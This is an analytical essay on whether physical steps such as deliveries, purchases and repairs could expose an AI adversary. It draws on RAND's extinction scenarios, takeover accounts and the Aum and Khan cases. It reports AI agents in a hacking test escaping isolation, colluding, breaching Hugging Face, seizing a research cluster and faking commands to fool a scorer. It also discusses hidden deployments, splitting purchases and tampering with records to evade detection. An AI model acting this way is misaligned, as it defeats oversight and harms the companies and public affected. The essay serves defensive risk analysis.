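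Most of these supplies would arrive even without an adversary, because Ginkgo orders plates and reagents for all its customers. A supplier who sees an order learns nothing about any one customer, and an adversary that uses the equipment lightly adds little to the total. The same deliveries would reveal much more if they went to the adversary's own laboratory, because all of them would be for its use.

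A machine can also work from stocks for a while without a delivery. Cutting the power in Ukraine took no new materials, and a van with a full battery can cross a city. A plan that lasts months needs several resupplies, and each delivery or repair gives someone another opportunity to look at the machine. A humanoid that needs a new elbow motor every week would have to go to a repair shop every week. The reliability that Lee is waiting for would make humanoids much more useful to their owners, but it would also end most of those visits.

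Robots may eventually do the repairs and loading too. Raw materials would still have to come from outside the building, and purchase controls would still apply to listed materials. In the GPT-5 project, Ginkgo built the DNA template itself but paid another company, Genewiz, to produce it in bulk.

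## How much of a dangerous plan must pass through touchpoints

A plan that relies on fragile robots would need frequent repairs and deliveries, while one that runs entirely on a rented server may need none. Most dangerous plans would fall somewhere between these two. The share of a plan's steps that are physical is the wrong measure of how easy it is to catch. As a small invented example shows, a plan that is 90% physical is not necessarily easy to catch, nor is one that is 5% physical necessarily almost impossible to catch.

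### Twenty steps, three of them physical

A plan might have 20 steps, 17 of them digital, such as reading, planning, sending messages and paying bills. In the other three, someone collects a box from a warehouse, carries it through the door of a building and turns on a switch inside. Cameras or guards cover all three places, so the plan has three physical touchpoints and is 15% physical.

Suppose a plan has 17 digital steps and three physical ones, which involve a warehouse, a door and a switch. If there is no other way to reach the goal, every attempt must include all three physical steps, however well the adversary carries out the digital ones. If it finds digital substitutes for the warehouse and the switch, only 5% of the plan is physical, but someone still has to walk through the door in every attempt. Another 80 digital steps would lower the share to 1% without changing what a guard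 at the door can detect.

Now suppose that there are several routes, meaning complete sequences of steps that reach the goal.

| Route | Steps | Physical touchpoints | Physical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Warehouse, door, switch | 15% |
| B | 50 | Door | 2% |
| C | 25 | Loading bay, switch | 8% |
| D | 40 | None | 0% |

Routes A and B both go through the door, so if only those two work, a guard there can see every attempt. If C also works, no single place lies on all the routes, but guards at the door and the loading bay would together cover every attempt. An adversary that can manage route D never has to pass either guard, even though the original plan is still 15% physical.

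The unavoidable touchpoints are the covered physical steps that every workable route includes. When a new laboratory technique or a newly connected machine adds a route, the set of unavoidable touchpoints can only shrink or stay the same. A law can add to the set by closing the routes that avoid a step, as when Luna's lease in San Francisco needed a human notary.

A touchpoint is avoidable if even one route works without it. Proving that it is unavoidable would require ruling out every alternative, including those nobody has thought of yet, so such claims are always provisional. They are most convincing when the reason is physical, for example when a heavy object has to get from one place to another, and much less convincing when the reason is that everybody currently does it that way.

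### The adversary picks the route

Suppose ten routes lead to a goal and nine go through the same gate. An adversary that chose at random would pass the gate nine times out of ten, but one that knew about the gate would always take the tenth route. An average over all the routes is useful for estimating protection against people who don't plan carefully, but much less useful for estimating protection against an opponent that compares the routes.

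An adversary can still take only the routes it knows about and can complete, and a longer route usually gives it more chances to fail. If each step works 95% of the time and any failure ends the attempt, a 20-step plan succeeds about 36% of the time and a 40-step plan about 13%. Guarding the short route therefore helps somewhat by pushing the adversary onto the long one. This benefit is smaller for digital steps, because a program can often repeat a failed step within seconds and with little effort.

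Whether any unavoidable touchpoint exists depends mostly on the goal.

### Digital harm and the Hugging Face breach

Stealing data, extorting money and sabotaging software can all happen entirely on networks. In July 2026, AI agents did real damage this way to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were copies of OpenAI models, mainly an unreleased research model, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Each copy was meant to work alone on its own exercise, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the copies got round both restrictions through weaknesses in an internal service that supplied them with software. They exchanged messages through that service.

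Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she reports that 1,200 separate agents found the illicit channel and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most already had a way to produce the answers to their exercises. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the automated scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their marks.

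Over a weekend the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and call in outside specialists. Its investigators reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

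The agents used chips and cables that OpenAI and Hugging Face had already bought for their ordinary work, and nobody broke into a building, collected a parcel or showed a passport. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous system had carried it out, but not which model. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after a security alert about its own systems.

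The agents also had more than one route. On 4 July their traffic knocked out the software service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and removed the weaknesses it knew about. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and set up another message board. One agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a different cloud platform. It found no answers there but kept its access as a base for later attacks.

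These agents are an imperfect example of an AI adversary. People had given them the exercises, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But nobody had told them to attack another company, and some recognised in their reasoning that doing so was probably unauthorised. The breach is strong evidence that digital harm has no unavoidable touchpoint, but much weaker evidence about plans that need material or equipment the adversary doesn't already have.

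An attacker can also cause physical harm through computer networks, as in the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015. Anyone who claims that a physical disaster requires a physical step by the attacker has to account for machines and weapons already in place that the attacker might use.

### RAND's three extinction scenarios

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2025, considers only attacks that would cause complete human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who also led the work on robots, ran the project with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove that hypothesis. Vermeer's Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, explains that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

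The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world's more than 12,000 warheads aren't enough to reach everybody directly or to make all farmland radioactive, and the resulting fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer still calls such a war cataclysmic, so the finding offers little reassurance about disasters short of extinction.

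An AI adversary would not need to take delivery of weapons that states have already deployed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three possibilities that RAND examined. A government might deliberately put an AI into the decision process, an AI might deceive the people with authority to launch, or it might gain unauthorised control through a network. In all three cases, guards at a missile base would probably see nothing unusual until the order arrived. Protection would depend on the officers who check the order and on how well the military isolates its systems.

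A pathogen would take much more physical work. RAND lists acquiring, designing, processing, weaponising and deploying it, and an AI would need people or generally capable robots to do these things. RAND couldn't establish that a pathogen was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 8,000, a pathogen would have to kill all but one person in a million, including those who had isolated themselves as soon as they heard about it.

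The AI would therefore have to follow up by finding isolated survivors. This adds many physical steps, but they would come after most of society had collapsed, when cameras might still be recording but nobody could send help. Only the touchpoints before the release, including purchases, deliveries and laboratory work, would be of much use. The DNA order that IFP considers so important is among them, but the nuclear route doesn't include one.

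### A few hundred megatons of gas

The third scenario came closest to refuting RAND's hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred megatons of them could make Earth uninhabitable. The world produces more plastic than that each year.

That is still an enormous amount of gas to make without anyone objecting. At 25 tonnes per lorry, 300 megatons, for example, would fill 12 million lorries, or about 3,300 a day for ten years. Factories could release the gas where they made it, but lorries or trains would still have to bring in the raw materials. However the work was organised, the plan would require physical work repeated thousands of times.

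Atmospheric measurements would also reveal the release. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported an unexplained rise of roughly 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned by international treaty, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. The amount in RAND's scenario is more than 20,000 times as large. An AI adversary would have to hide the purpose of a large industry and then explain away its effects.

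RAND lists this concealment among the things the AI would need. According to The Sociable, RAND calls the scenario a "true extinction threat" but says the AI's role in it is unclear. A human organisation with enough money and patience could also build the factories, so part of the threat comes from the technology rather than from AI.

### Four capabilities and the objections to the study

Across the three scenarios, RAND identifies four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as its objective. It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide its actions long enough to succeed. Finally, it would have to keep running without human maintainers. RAND concludes that an AI that lacked any of the four would fail.

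Surveillance built for people is mainly relevant to an AI's helpers and its efforts to hide its plan. If RAND is right that hiding is necessary, exposing the plan early enough would stop it, whatever the AI's other abilities, but only if people objected to what they saw and could still act.

Critics object that extinction is the wrong test, because an AI that wanted to control people wouldn't have to kill them all, and could do what it liked with them afterwards. Killing a small fraction of a country's people can be enough to break its resistance. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed roughly a thousand people, about 0.01% of a population of nearly nine million. The Dutch army surrendered the next day, under threat of the same for Utrecht.

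This is a fair criticism of using the study as reassurance. But the Dutch example supports the critics less than it seems to, because a large German army was already in the country. The bombing ended the fighting, and soldiers, police and officials then ran the occupation for five years, doing physical work in public. An AI without a body would need a replacement for these people, or a population that obeyed without seeing any enforcers.

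Another objection is that three methods are far too few. An AI adversary chooses its own method, and a very capable one might choose something that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hadn't considered. This reasoning is valid, and it applies to every claim about unavoidable touchpoints. But we can't assess a method that nobody can describe, so the objection makes RAND's conclusion less certain without supporting a different one.

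The study notes that a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed. Combining methods can make the goal easier to reach, but it doesn't remove touchpoints by itself. An adversary that needs both a pathogen and a nuclear strike has to complete the steps for both. If either would be enough, it only has to complete the easier set.

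### More computing power

An AI adversary might first want more hardware, so that it could run more copies of itself or train a stronger successor. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* lists acquiring hardware among the likely features of a takeover. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, and ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.)

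The Hugging Face agents expanded their computing power without buying or renting anything. OpenAI had started each agent as a separate test with its own share of computing time. Once the agents could exchange messages, they pooled their work and computing. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI had already paid for the chips and electricity, and the agents needed no deliveries.

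Similarly, better software lets an adversary do more with the chips it already has, and no customs record or satellite image would show any change.

An adversary that wanted more computing power than the world's existing chips could provide would need new chips and buildings to put them in, so it could not avoid relying on physical production. But chip makers and data-centre companies already do this work for their customers, and a delivery to Memphis looks the same whoever eventually controls the servers. The adversary would have to arrange its own deliveries only if it wanted hardware that no human company owned or could switch off.

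Chip controls are therefore most useful against an adversary that tries to build a separate, secret supply of chips. An adversary that takes over part of someone else's supply has to act on the network instead.

### How a takeover is supposed to work

Lasting control of a society is the most ambitious of these goals, and researchers disagree most about how much physical work it would take. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. This could be a bad incident at one company that lasts only an afternoon, whereas in a takeover people would be unable to regain control.

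In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential account, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI first prepares covertly. It gathers resources while hiding its abilities and aims, and it behaves as cooperatively as its makers hope. It acts openly only when it is strong enough that opposition would make no difference. MIRI similarly expects a superintelligence to avoid causing concern until it is confident that a first strike will succeed, and to pay or deceive people when it needs physical work done.

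Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave a much-discussed example in 2022. An AI emails designs to companies that make biological molecules to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to combine what arrives. The result is a microscopic factory that can build more advanced machines, which spread and eventually kill everyone. Yudkowsky meant this as a lower bound on what a sufficiently intelligent system could do, and he expected a real one to find a better plan.

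Even in this minimal story, a company receives an order, a carrier delivers a parcel and a person works at a bench. These touchpoints all come at the beginning and would look like ordinary scientific business. After that, the machines copy themselves and the plan no longer needs people.

These accounts rest on several premises, and someone can accept one and reject another.

### Can an AI prepare in secret?

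Today's AI systems probably couldn't sustain Bostrom's covert phase. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

The article appeared after the Hugging Face breach, which gives mixed evidence about how well AI agents conceal their actions. Those agents hid their activity poorly, leaving tens of thousands of messages where investigators could read them. But in about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra's team examined, agents pretended to run one command while running another. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, and most of the fakes were small, fairly obvious tests. Cotra did not see them succeed in altering old records, but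 the same techniques would affect logs that people read.

Supporters of the takeover argument mostly aren't talking about present systems. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares worry about a future AI smarter than humanity collectively, as a critical article in Lawfare explains. The clumsiness of current agents doesn't refute them, because a superintelligence would by definition plan better. But it suggests that dangerous but careless systems may come first, and those might be easier to catch.

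### Can thinking replace experiments?

Sceptics find the new technology in these stories harder to believe than the secrecy. An AI might read every scientific paper in a day, but it would still have to find out whether its design worked, which takes precise equipment, particular materials, measurements and many failed attempts. Even with clever people and plenty of money, the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out, and a chip factory takes years to go from plan to production. Nobody has yet built a working prototype of a factory the size of a bacterium.

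The board game Go is a poor comparison with biology, though people who expect fast progress sometimes cite AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go within about a day by playing against itself. AlphaZero could play millions of games inside a computer because the rules of Go fit entirely there, but an artificial scientist can't learn how a cell behaves by interacting with a copy of itself.

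MIRI answers that nature already shows what is possible. It describes algae as solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day, and it expects a superintelligence at least to match what biology has achieved. The existence of algae is a reasonable argument that small self-copying machines are possible. It doesn't show how many experiments it would take to design a new one, or how many deliveries the laboratory would receive during that work.

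GPT-5's work at Ginkgo gives some support to each side. The model needed only a few rounds of experiments to improve a process, but they took months, and people supplied the reagents throughout. If a new weapon needed a programme several times as large, people would have many chances to ask what the work was for, but they might have very few if a future AI needed only a few dozen well-chosen experiments.

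A machine that can copy itself could have an especially large effect on the number of touchpoints. At one doubling a day, a gram of such machines would become about a million tonnes in 40 days if nothing ran short. In practice something does run short, as it does for algae in the sea. Even so, a plan built on such a machine might need only a few parcels at the start. Without one, the adversary needs factories, which need land, workers and a steady flow of lorries. Much of the disagreement about whether cameras and customs could matter in a takeover is about whether such a machine can be built.

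### Will people help, and can others defend themselves?

The takeover stories also assume that people will do the physical work an AI can't. Sceptics point out that political leaders usually win loyalty by being there in person and dealing with people over many years, which an AI on a screen may struggle to match. Governments can freeze its accounts if it pays people instead, and if it recruits a human leader to speak for it, it would depend on that person.

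This criticism is stronger when the AI needs an army than when it needs a few errands done. MIRI thinks manipulation could be as simple as paying someone online to do a task without explaining its significance. The workers on RentAHuman didn't need any loyalty to the account that hired them, but someone who could correctly assemble an unknown biological product would be much harder to find there.

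Defenders might have powerful AI too. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes this objection to the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Buterin argues that the scenario gives the hostile AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same. If AI can transform biology, people could presumably also use it to detect and resist diseases, so an attack with a pathogen would be far from certain to work.

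A commenter in the forum discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* replies that the same AIs would be designing the defences. In the scenario, all the best systems have formed an alliance. If a sensor or vaccine threatened their plan, they could fail to invent it or produce a bad version. The commenter thinks Buterin's picture depends on many independent AIs competing, and doubts that even hundreds of companies would bring that about, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

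The reply is strong within the scenario, but an alliance of all the best AIs is a large assumption. The reply also applies only to defences that don't exist yet. Number-plate cameras, paper records and guards who know the staff by sight already exist, and a hostile AI had no part in their design, though it might still be able to tamper with the ones that run on software.

After a takeover that killed most people, the AI would also have to keep its own power stations running. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could be that self-sufficient. MIRI expects that a superintelligence would need humans only briefly, if at all. During that time, an AI that had seized control would depend on millions of people going to work, so it would have to keep them alive and either unaware of its control or obedient.

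### Power that people hand over openly

Companies and governments have good reasons to give AI systems control over physical things, so an AI may not have to acquire physical power against people's wishes, although all these scenarios assume it does. A port's owners will put an AI in charge if it can run the port more cheaply than the current managers. In one ending of Kokotajlo's scenario, governments let AI systems build and run whole zones of robot factories, where every robot has a legitimate owner and a permit, and the AI turns on people only when it no longer needs them.

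Cotra describes a less dramatic version that starts inside an AI company. AI agents there secretly run unauthorized copies of themselves and interfere with the systems that should detect them. They draw newer, more capable models into their group. Meanwhile, the company keeps buying chips and hands more of its work to its AI systems, until the hidden group effectively controls the development of future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend completely on those models, and the group could seize military power.

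Until the last step, this route has no illicit touchpoint. Lorries bring servers to a data centre whose owner ordered them, and soldiers install software that their ministry bought. Surveillance records all of this accurately. The AI has to hide its aims, some copies of itself and its interference with monitoring, but all of these are digital. The requirement RAND identifies, that an AI conceal its actions, is much easier to meet when people have authorised most of them.

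In her original article, Cotra put the Hugging Face incident at "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". After readers asked by what mechanism, she added an explanation on 30 August. She expects frontier agents to be capable of establishing a hidden deployment within about six months, and calls the rest of the path plausible without giving a date. She had unusually good access to the evidence, but this is one investigator's personal opinion. The later steps also depend on many people at the company and in government missing or ignoring what is happening for a long time.

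Gradual delegation could produce the same result without a hidden deployment. Somani and colleagues observe that AI systems are increasingly embedded in essential infrastructure and services. If an AI already runs a country's ports, power grid and hospitals when it begins to pursue its own aims, the physical steps have been taken. Lawyers and officials approved them one at a time, probably for sound reasons. This is route D, except that the adversary didn't have to find it.

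The useful checks on this route come when people hand over control, because somebody has to sign a contract or change a list of permissions and could insist on keeping a way to take the power back. A manager who refuses to delegate may lose business to a competitor who agrees, which is why MIRI expects economic incentives to push people towards delegation. Dependence also varies a good deal between systems. The Ukrainian distributors could fall back on manual switches and on crews who knew how to use them. A utility that let those crews go because an AI ran the grid more cheaply would lose that option, and its records would show only ordinary redundancies.

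## Whether what is seen is recognised in time

Most delivery notes, number-plate reads and redundancy records are accurate, but nobody reading them would think of an AI adversary. A touchpoint protects people only if somebody understands what happened there and still has time to respond.

### Observed, recognised, acted on

Three probabilities determine whether one touchpoint stops a plan. A camera, clerk or sensor observes the step with probability o. Someone who has the record recognises the step as part of something dangerous with probability f. Someone then acts in time with probability a. The chance of a useful detection is the product:

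p = o × f × a

Suppose, with invented values, that a delivery has a 50% chance of leaving a record, that 20% of such records would worry whoever looked at them, and that this worry would lead to timely action 80% of the time. Then p is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8%.

With these values, perfect recognition would raise p from 8% to 40%, compared with 16% for perfect observation and 10% for a perfect response. Real values will differ, but recognition is often low in controls built for people, including customs declarations.

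If each touchpoint in a plan independently has an 8% chance of being detected, defenders have about a 28% chance of detecting at least one of four touchpoints (1 − 0.92⁴), and an 81% chance with twenty. But if detection fails at all the touchpoints for the same reason, the chance stays at 8%, however many there are.

### Why touchpoints fail together

A front company with a real director, a real address and a healthy bank balance will satisfy the bank, the supplier, the carrier and customs. All four checks depend on the company being what it claims to be, so it will usually pass all of them or fail all of them.

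A shared belief has the same effect. If everybody who handles a crate thinks it holds parts for the oil industry, each of them has an explanation for anything odd about it. Agencies that buy the same risk-scoring software miss the same things, and an intruder who gets into a shared database can corrupt the evidence for everyone who relies on it.

Most real cases fall between complete independence and complete dependence. Suppose the adversary's cover story fools everybody half the time, and in the other half each touchpoint has a 16% chance of detection. The average for one touchpoint is still 8%. Four touchpoints give a 25% chance of detection, which is not much worse than before. Twenty give only 48%, and no number of touchpoints could give more than 50%.

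Checks are more independent when they examine different things. A clerk who reads the paperwork, a guard who weighs the crate and a neighbour who notices a bad smell will make different mistakes.

### Eight true alarms among 100,000

Recognition is hard partly because dangerous events are rare. Suppose a system handles 10 million transactions in a year, and 10 of them belong to a dangerous plan. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous transactions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 8 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 12,500 would be true.

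At fifteen minutes per alarm, about fifteen full-time staff could review them all in a year. That's affordable, but in fifteen minutes a reviewer can do little more than reread the paperwork, which a careful adversary will have got right. Visiting every flagged customer for a day would take about 450 inspectors. A reviewer who handled 30 alarms a day would go nearly two years, on average, between true ones, and would have good reason to expect the next one to be false. The guards at Y-12 had got used to false alarms in much the same way.

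A second test helps greatly if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Such a test, if as accurate as the first, would leave about 6 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, which five inspectors could visit in a year. A second test that used the same information would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

Having a suspect also makes the problem much easier. If detectives test only 1,000 people connected with someone they already distrust, and 5 of them are dangerous, the original test gives 4 true alarms and 10 false ones. Narrowing the search this way is a large part of why surveillance built for people works as well as it does.

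Two human cases show what can happen when a plan leaves large physical traces. Both eventually came to light, so we can't infer from them how often such plans stay hidden.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. They killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000.

The cult was large, but a senior American law enforcement official told staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that "they weren't on our radar screen". The staff's statement, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), put the cult at 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, with more than $1 billion in assets. It had offices in New York, Bonn and Moscow. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), in *Politics and the Life Sciences*, investigators later found that it had acquired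 more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients.

Japanese police knew far more. Kakimi Takashi, who oversaw the investigation at the National Police Agency, published his account in 2025. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review on nippon.com, summarises it. The table combines his account with reporting from The Christian Science Monitor (*Japan Hunts for Culprits In Tokyo Subway Attack*) and the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ).

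| When | What there was to notice | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | A lawyer who opposed the cult vanished with his wife and son | Kanagawa police |
| July 1993 | Noxious fumes came from the cult's buildings in Tokyo | The press |
| Summer 1994 | A company linked to the cult had bought chemicals that could be used for sarin | Nagano police |
| Summer 1994 | A cult newsletter had mentioned sarin | Kanagawa police |
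| September 1994 | Fumes had killed plants near a cult site in Yamanashi | Someone who complained, then Kanagawa police |
| 16 November 1994 | Soil from near the site contained sarin residue | The National Police Agency's laboratory |
| 1 January 1995 | The residue was front-page news | Readers of the *Yomiuri Shimbun* |

The cult carried out a first attack between the fumes in Tokyo and those in Yamanashi. In June 1994 it released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring 140, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency. The Nagano police's main suspect was a local man who kept chemicals at home. The gas had left his wife in a coma.

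The correct explanation took months to emerge because each police force had only part of the evidence. Nagano police knew about the purchases, while Kanagawa police had the newsletter and the missing lawyer's case. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the cult also sued a pesticide maker in the village, claiming the firm was responsible for the residue.

By mid-November the National Police Agency had both the suspicion and the laboratory result. The attack came 124 days later. In that time officials worried that a raid would endanger their officers, who would need protective clothing from the Defense Agency. They wanted experienced Tokyo investigators, but the Tokyo force had no jurisdiction because it had no case against the cult. The Kobe earthquake in January also occupied the police. In February, cult members kidnapped a man in Tokyo, who died, and this gave the Tokyo police a case.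 They set the raid for 22 March, which turned out to be two days after the attack.

Japan's Ministry of Justice explains in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* that press reports made Aum Shinrikyo's leaders fear a police raid, and that they ordered the attack to prevent it. Six followers also worked in the Tokyo police, so someone may have warned the cult directly. Acting slowly after recognising a threat can therefore make things worse, because it gives the other side a reason to attack sooner.

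Given the soil test, it is hard to accept what a police officer who had worked on the case told the nippon.com reviewer, that nobody could have foreseen the attack. In ABC News's *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, a lawyer for the victims says "it could have been prevented", and the reviewer wishes the police had raided the site that November. Both may well be right, though a badly equipped raid might also have led to a release of gas. When police did raid the site, they carried a caged canary to warn them of poison.

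### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who stole European designs for enriching uranium, used them in Pakistan's bomb programme and later sold the technology to other countries. Unlike Aum, he was under surveillance by intelligence services almost from the start. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) describes how Dutch intelligence began to monitor him soon after he joined a contractor in the Netherlands in 1972, because he asked about technical matters outside his job. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that the surveillance could continue.

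Western intelligence services were watching Khan, and already considered his purchases sinister, when he reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed in the mid-1980s, with the surplus meant for export. According to Laufer, they missed this change completely because they believed he was working only for Pakistan. He went on to supply Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Each participant in A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network saw little that would reveal its purpose. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* describes how the network sent controlled goods under false end-user documents to places with weak export controls. In Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, the head of the UN's nuclear agency explains that one country might design a component, another make it and a third ship it. In December 2001 a Malaysian engineering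 firm took a $13 million contract for 25,000 parts. Its representatives later said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai.

By early 2000, intelligence had shown that Khan was at the centre of an international network, according to the official British Iraq Inquiry. The British and American governments didn't close it at once because they wanted to learn who else was buying. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* (2003) reports that in late September 2003 they discovered that a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. With help from the German government and the ship's owners, they diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto.

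The owners' managing director told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the label on the cargo read "building materials". A customs officer with only that label would have had no reason to stop it. But the Americans and Italians reportedly gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and took off five, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023). They knew which containers to take because they had informers inside the network. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of an American commission's report on intelligence, calls having those informers critical and finds that technical collection, such as satellite imagery, added only a little information about Libya's nuclear programme.

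The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the seizure led to a raid on a plant in Johannesburg, where the network had built another part of the system. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December.

The seizure was a remarkable success, but it came late, as the cargo was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. Laufer records that another container of parts reached Libya in March 2004, and the authorities learned of it from the Libyans. Iran had been receiving parts since about 1989. How much Khan's help mattered to Iran is still disputed, but watching him instead of stopping him clearly did some harm.

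### When the planner is an AI

Police in the Aum case knew the cult's address, and the agencies that followed Khan knew his name for thirty years. With an AI adversary, investigators might have neither a name nor an address. They would then have to start from the 10 million transactions, with the false alarms those produce, instead of the 1,000 people around a suspect. A helper or a front company could still become the suspect, as in the laptop-farm cases, but only if someone noticed one of them first.

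Generous and colleagues warn that AI could also make it hard to identify who was behind an attack, because the weapon is difficult to trace or because false information points to someone else. Even without AI to mislead them, the police in Matsumoto spent weeks investigating the wrong man.

An AI could also split its purchases into many small ones more patiently than a person would. This helps it avoid detection only if the chance of recognising a purchase falls much faster than the purchase's size. Suppose the adversary replaces the delivery in the first example with twenty small ones. If each is one-twentieth as likely to be recognised, p for each falls to 0.4%, and the chance that at least one is detected is 7.7%, almost the same as before. If each is one-fortieth as likely to be recognised, the chance that at least one is detected falls to 3.9%. Reporting thresholds can make splitting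 effective, because a sale just below the threshold may produce no report.

Tampering with records is harder to quantify. Aum could, at most, learn what a few followers in the police had heard. An AI adversary inside a police network might read the date of the raid as soon as someone typed it. It might also delete a plate read or lower a risk score, and if several agencies share the database, one change would affect them all. It couldn't easily alter a signed paper receipt, a courier's memory or the residue in a patch of soil, so the best way to check a suspicious digital record may be to send somebody to look.

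Generous and colleagues raise the related problem that developers train AI systems on text that includes defenders' methods for detecting malicious behaviour and their public discussions of how to counter it. The researchers compare this to handing an adversary one's war plans. They want stronger secrecy, disciplined monitoring for rogue AI, and trained teams with resources already in place. Such teams would raise a, which the Japanese police lacked between November and March.

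### Joining the records

AI could help the defenders too. A program can read every record, doesn't get tired after many false alarms, and can compare files that no single official would see together.

In the earlier plan with four touchpoints, each has an even chance of leaving a record, so the chance that at least two do is 69%. If any one record looks innocent, but an analyst who sees two together recognises the danger half the time, and someone then acts in time in four cases out of five, the chance of stopping the plan is about 27%. These numbers are also invented, but the example shows how joining records could be useful even when every separate check fails.

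The Aum case supports this up to a point. Software that compared the Nagano and Kanagawa files in August 1994 might have led to soil sampling two months earlier. It might also have produced a long list of farms, factories and small religious groups with chemicals and annoyed neighbours. It would have done nothing about protective clothing or jurisdiction. Better analysis raises f, but the police had already recognised the danger at Aum's site by November.

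Software can also give too much weight to the kind of data it has most of. American analysts had a lot of information about what Libya was buying but much less about what it could do with those purchases. In 2001 they judged that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007, though in 1999 they had put the date at 2015. *Case Study* concludes that analysts often mistook buying parts for being able to make them work. A program trained mostly on purchase records could easily make the same mistake.

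If an AI does the analysis, the defenders also have to trust that AI. If an adversary could influence that one system, all the joined checks would fail together.

### People who report something

Insiders were decisive in the Khan case because they knew what the network was for. An AI adversary can hide its purpose from everyone it hires, so it may have no insiders of this kind, who make the best informers.

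But people can give useful warnings without understanding what they have seen. Whoever complained about the dead plants in Yamanashi didn't need to know anything about nerve agents, yet the complaint led to the soil test that gave the police their strongest evidence before the attack. A supplier who can't see why a small firm needs its third order in a month, or a helper who finds the instructions strange, could also start an investigation by reporting it.

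Such tips don't rely on the paperwork, so they are less likely to be wrong in the same cases as the other checks. Some are false alarms, and they work only if someone follows them up. Lawyers for Aum's victims reported the leader's sermons about sarin to the Kanagawa police in April 1994, two months before the Matsumoto attack, and by their account the police took little notice.

### The value of delay

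A physical step takes time even if nobody detects it. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges in September 2000. By October 2003, it had received several shipments but still had no working plant. RUSI notes that much of the equipment barely left its packing crates. Some of it was of such poor quality that Khan had to send replacements. During those years, the intelligence agencies went from having a partial picture of the network to knowing which containers to unload.

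Dowse, a British official, told the Iraq Inquiry that by 2001 international controls had "clearly delayed and obstructed proliferation", although determined states were still making progress. He called the controls "important but not sufficient", which seems fair.

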